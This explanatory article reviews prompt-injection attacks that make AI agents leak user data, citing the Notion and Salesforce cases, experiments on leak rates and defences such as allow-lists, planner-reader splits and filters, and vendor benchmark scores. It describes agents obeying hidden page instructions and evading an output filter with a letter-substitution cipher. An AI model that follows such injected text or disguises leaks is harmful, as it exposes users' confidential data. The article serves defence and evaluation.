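An allow-list, which blocks every destination not on it, would have stopped the September attack, provided the software also checked where redirects led. CodeIntegrity's domain would not have been on any customer's list. But choosing the entries is difficult. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, allowed access to Anthropic's own programming interface. PromptArmor showed in January 2026 that hidden instructions could make the agent upload a user's files there, to the attacker's account. In a 2025 case at Salesforce, the list of permitted image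 sources still included a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers registered it and received customer data. A domain is safe to list only if outsiders can't collect data through it, which is a stricter condition than having a trustworthy owner.

### Asking the user

Requiring the user to approve the web request would have given them a chance to notice client names in the address. But the attacker's domain name sounded like it belonged to a client database, and a user expecting a summary might have approved the request without reading it.

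Anthropic tested how carefully people read approval requests in a study of 1,053 paid software developers, which Willison discussed in August 2026. Partway through a coding session, the developers saw a request to approve a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused. Anthropic published the figure while making an automatic check the default in its coding agent, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. The study also tested commands rather than web addresses. Even so, the refusal rate was so low that a company should not treat approval as its main protection.

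Approval is more useful when users are rarely asked for it. OpenAI's check lets known public addresses through and interrupts the user only for others. Lan and colleagues object to requiring approval for every request because it removes much of the benefit of automation and because users often can't judge whether a technical-sounding request is legitimate.

### Two experiments on leaking agents

Lan and colleagues at eBay measured how often an agent would leak data with no safeguards in place. They built an agent on their own machines with qwen2.5:7b, a small open model, and put sensitive data in its prompt. The user always asked it to summarise a web page, which contained instructions to send the data to a server the team controlled. The team varied which part of the page held the instructions, whether the links were direct or redirected, and whether they had the agent send the data whole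 or in four pieces.

The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs, or 88%. It never did so in 120 runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks the visible answer looked normal, so checking the answers would have missed nearly all of them. Sending the data in pieces made the attack less reliable but harder to spot, because each request contained only a few characters.

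The team then tried several defences against one version of the attack, with 30 runs for each.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send data | Runs in which data got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Standing instruction never to obey web content | 67% | 67% |
| Markers around untrusted text | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction and markers together | 57% | 57% |
| Allow-list | 100% | 0% |

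With the allow-list in place, the agent obeyed the page every time but leaked nothing, as expected, because the attacker's domain was not on the list. The setup also favoured the attacker, for example by using a weak model and putting the secret in the prompt from the start. The 88% is therefore a poor estimate of the risk in Notion, but the difference between the defences is informative.

*The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) tested whether a stronger model would close that gap by refusing, using GPT-4o and five smaller models. The agent held a secret code that it was allowed to send only to one trusted server, and its task was again to summarise a page. The tools only recorded what the agent tried to do, so no data left the machine. An attack counted as successful only if the agent leaked the code after reading the poisoned page but not after reading a clean one.

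GPT-4o leaked nothing in 200 trials with ten openly worded types of attack. In another 160 trials, most of which presented the same leak as routine technical procedure, it leaked data in 40%, and two of the wordings worked every time. The success rate of one effective attack ranged from 0% to 100% across five phrasings, and an attacker who tried three of the five had about a 96% chance that at least one would work. Thirteen newly invented approaches failed in all 130 trials. Adapting an attack that works is much easier than devising a new one, and CodeIntegrity's hidden text, which also presented the leak as routine work, has been public since September 2025.

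Rahman and Kim ran most of their comparison of defences on another small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The unprotected agent leaked in 21% of trials with the routine-sounding attacks, compared with 33% when it used SecAlign, a published method of training models to resist injections. The difference is small enough to be chance, but SecAlign clearly didn't stop these attacks. It did block all 20 attempts using the simpler type of injection it was designed for.

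Scanning outgoing data for the secret code was unreliable. Rahman and Kim wrote a filter that recognised the code in several disguises, but GPT-4o got past it every time with a simple letter-substitution cipher that the filter wasn't built to decode. An allow-list of approved destinations cut leaks to zero because it checks only where data is going, so disguising the code makes no difference.

Splitting the agent into a planner and a reader also cut leaks to zero. The planner chose the tool calls without seeing the web page, and the reader summarised the page without being given the secret. In Notion, a planner would receive the request to summarise the PDF and pass the file to a reader with no tools and no access to the workspace. The hidden text might spoil the summary, but the reader could not open the client list.

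The split agent produced a useful summary in nine of ten runs with clean pages. But summarising suits this design because the plan doesn't depend on what the page says. If a page said that the budget had moved to another page, that note would have to reach the planner, and passing on such notes again gives an attacker a way to influence the planner.

All six models were old or small by the time the experiment appeared in August 2026. Rahman and Kim also tried the routine-sounding attacks on the ChatGPT product, which leaked in none of 48 trials. They could not tell whether a newer model, a filter or something else had protected it. They looked for the secret only in ChatGPT's replies, so the result is weak evidence about leaks through web addresses.

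### How well current models resist

Newer models resist such attacks much better. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, reports results on a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built from 1,804 attacks. Attackers succeeded against the model 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with 15. In the tests of tool use, the category closest to Notion's agent, the rate was 0.0% after 15 attempts. With the same number of attempts, attackers succeeded 9.2% of the time against the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others.

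Besides those fixed attacks, Gray Swan used an automated attacker that it had trained on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, and gave it 200 attempts at each scenario. The attacker broke Fable 5.1 at least once in 31 scenarios, or in 18 when Anthropic added detectors for injected instructions. Anthropic points out that real attackers rarely get to practise on the exact system they are targeting, but someone targeting Notion's agent can buy a Notion account and practise on it.

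A poisoned PDF is an indirect attack, meaning one hidden in outside content. In August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of direct attacks but 3.77% of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). GPT-6 Sol's October score on indirect attacks was only about one percentage point better.

Results are worse on long office tasks. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* gives attackers five tries at each test case, with goals that include data theft and ransomware. Attacks succeeded in 4.3% of cases against Gemini 4 Argon, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% against Claude Fable 5.2, compared with an average of 34.9% across the 21 models first tested. They succeeded in 31.4% of cases against Kimi K3, one of the models available in Notion this year. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits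 from a demanding test, but the large differences between models are a good reason to choose a model carefully.

A perfect score on a security test shows only that the agent resisted the attacks that were tried, and an attacker can use others. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its coding agent with the automatic check switched on. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes how a security researcher, Johann Rehberger, then designed an attack for that agent that succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample.

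### Can anyone make an agent secure enough?

Schneier said the September demonstration showed that companies should stop and think before deploying any agent. "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks," he wrote. His reason was that a language model can't tell an authorised command from untrusted data. He accused most developers of pretending the problem didn't exist.

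Notion and OpenAI both argue for several layers of defence that limit the damage when an injection succeeds. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie, so the company's software caps the refunds instead of relying on the worker to spot every lie. OpenAI also doubts that filters on incoming text can stop injections, because recognising a well-written injection is as hard as recognising a lie. It cites a 2025 attack on ChatGPT, disguised as an ordinary work email, that succeeded in 50% of tests.

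Schneier's argument is strong against relying on the model's judgement, and later results support him. It is weaker against limits that software enforces outside the model, because an agent that can't send data to an attacker won't leak it, even if hidden text has fooled it. In practice, though, companies keep overlooking ways for data to get out. Atlassian left a tool in place, and Notion's later leak went through an image.

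A second detector adds little protection if the same wording can get past both. Pairing a detector with an allow-list helps more, because the two fail for different reasons.

OpenAI went furthest with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that reached personal and small-business accounts in June 2026. It restricts outgoing network requests that could carry data to an attacker. Injections can still arrive through uploaded files or stored copies of web pages, and OpenAI warns that they may make an answer wrong. Willison welcomed the setting because its limits don't depend on an AI's judgement, but he concluded from this that ChatGPT's default settings don't provide robust protection against a determined attacker. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said Lockdown Mode was "not meant for everyone" because it makes ChatGPT less useful, and recommended it to people whose work or data puts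 them at higher risk.
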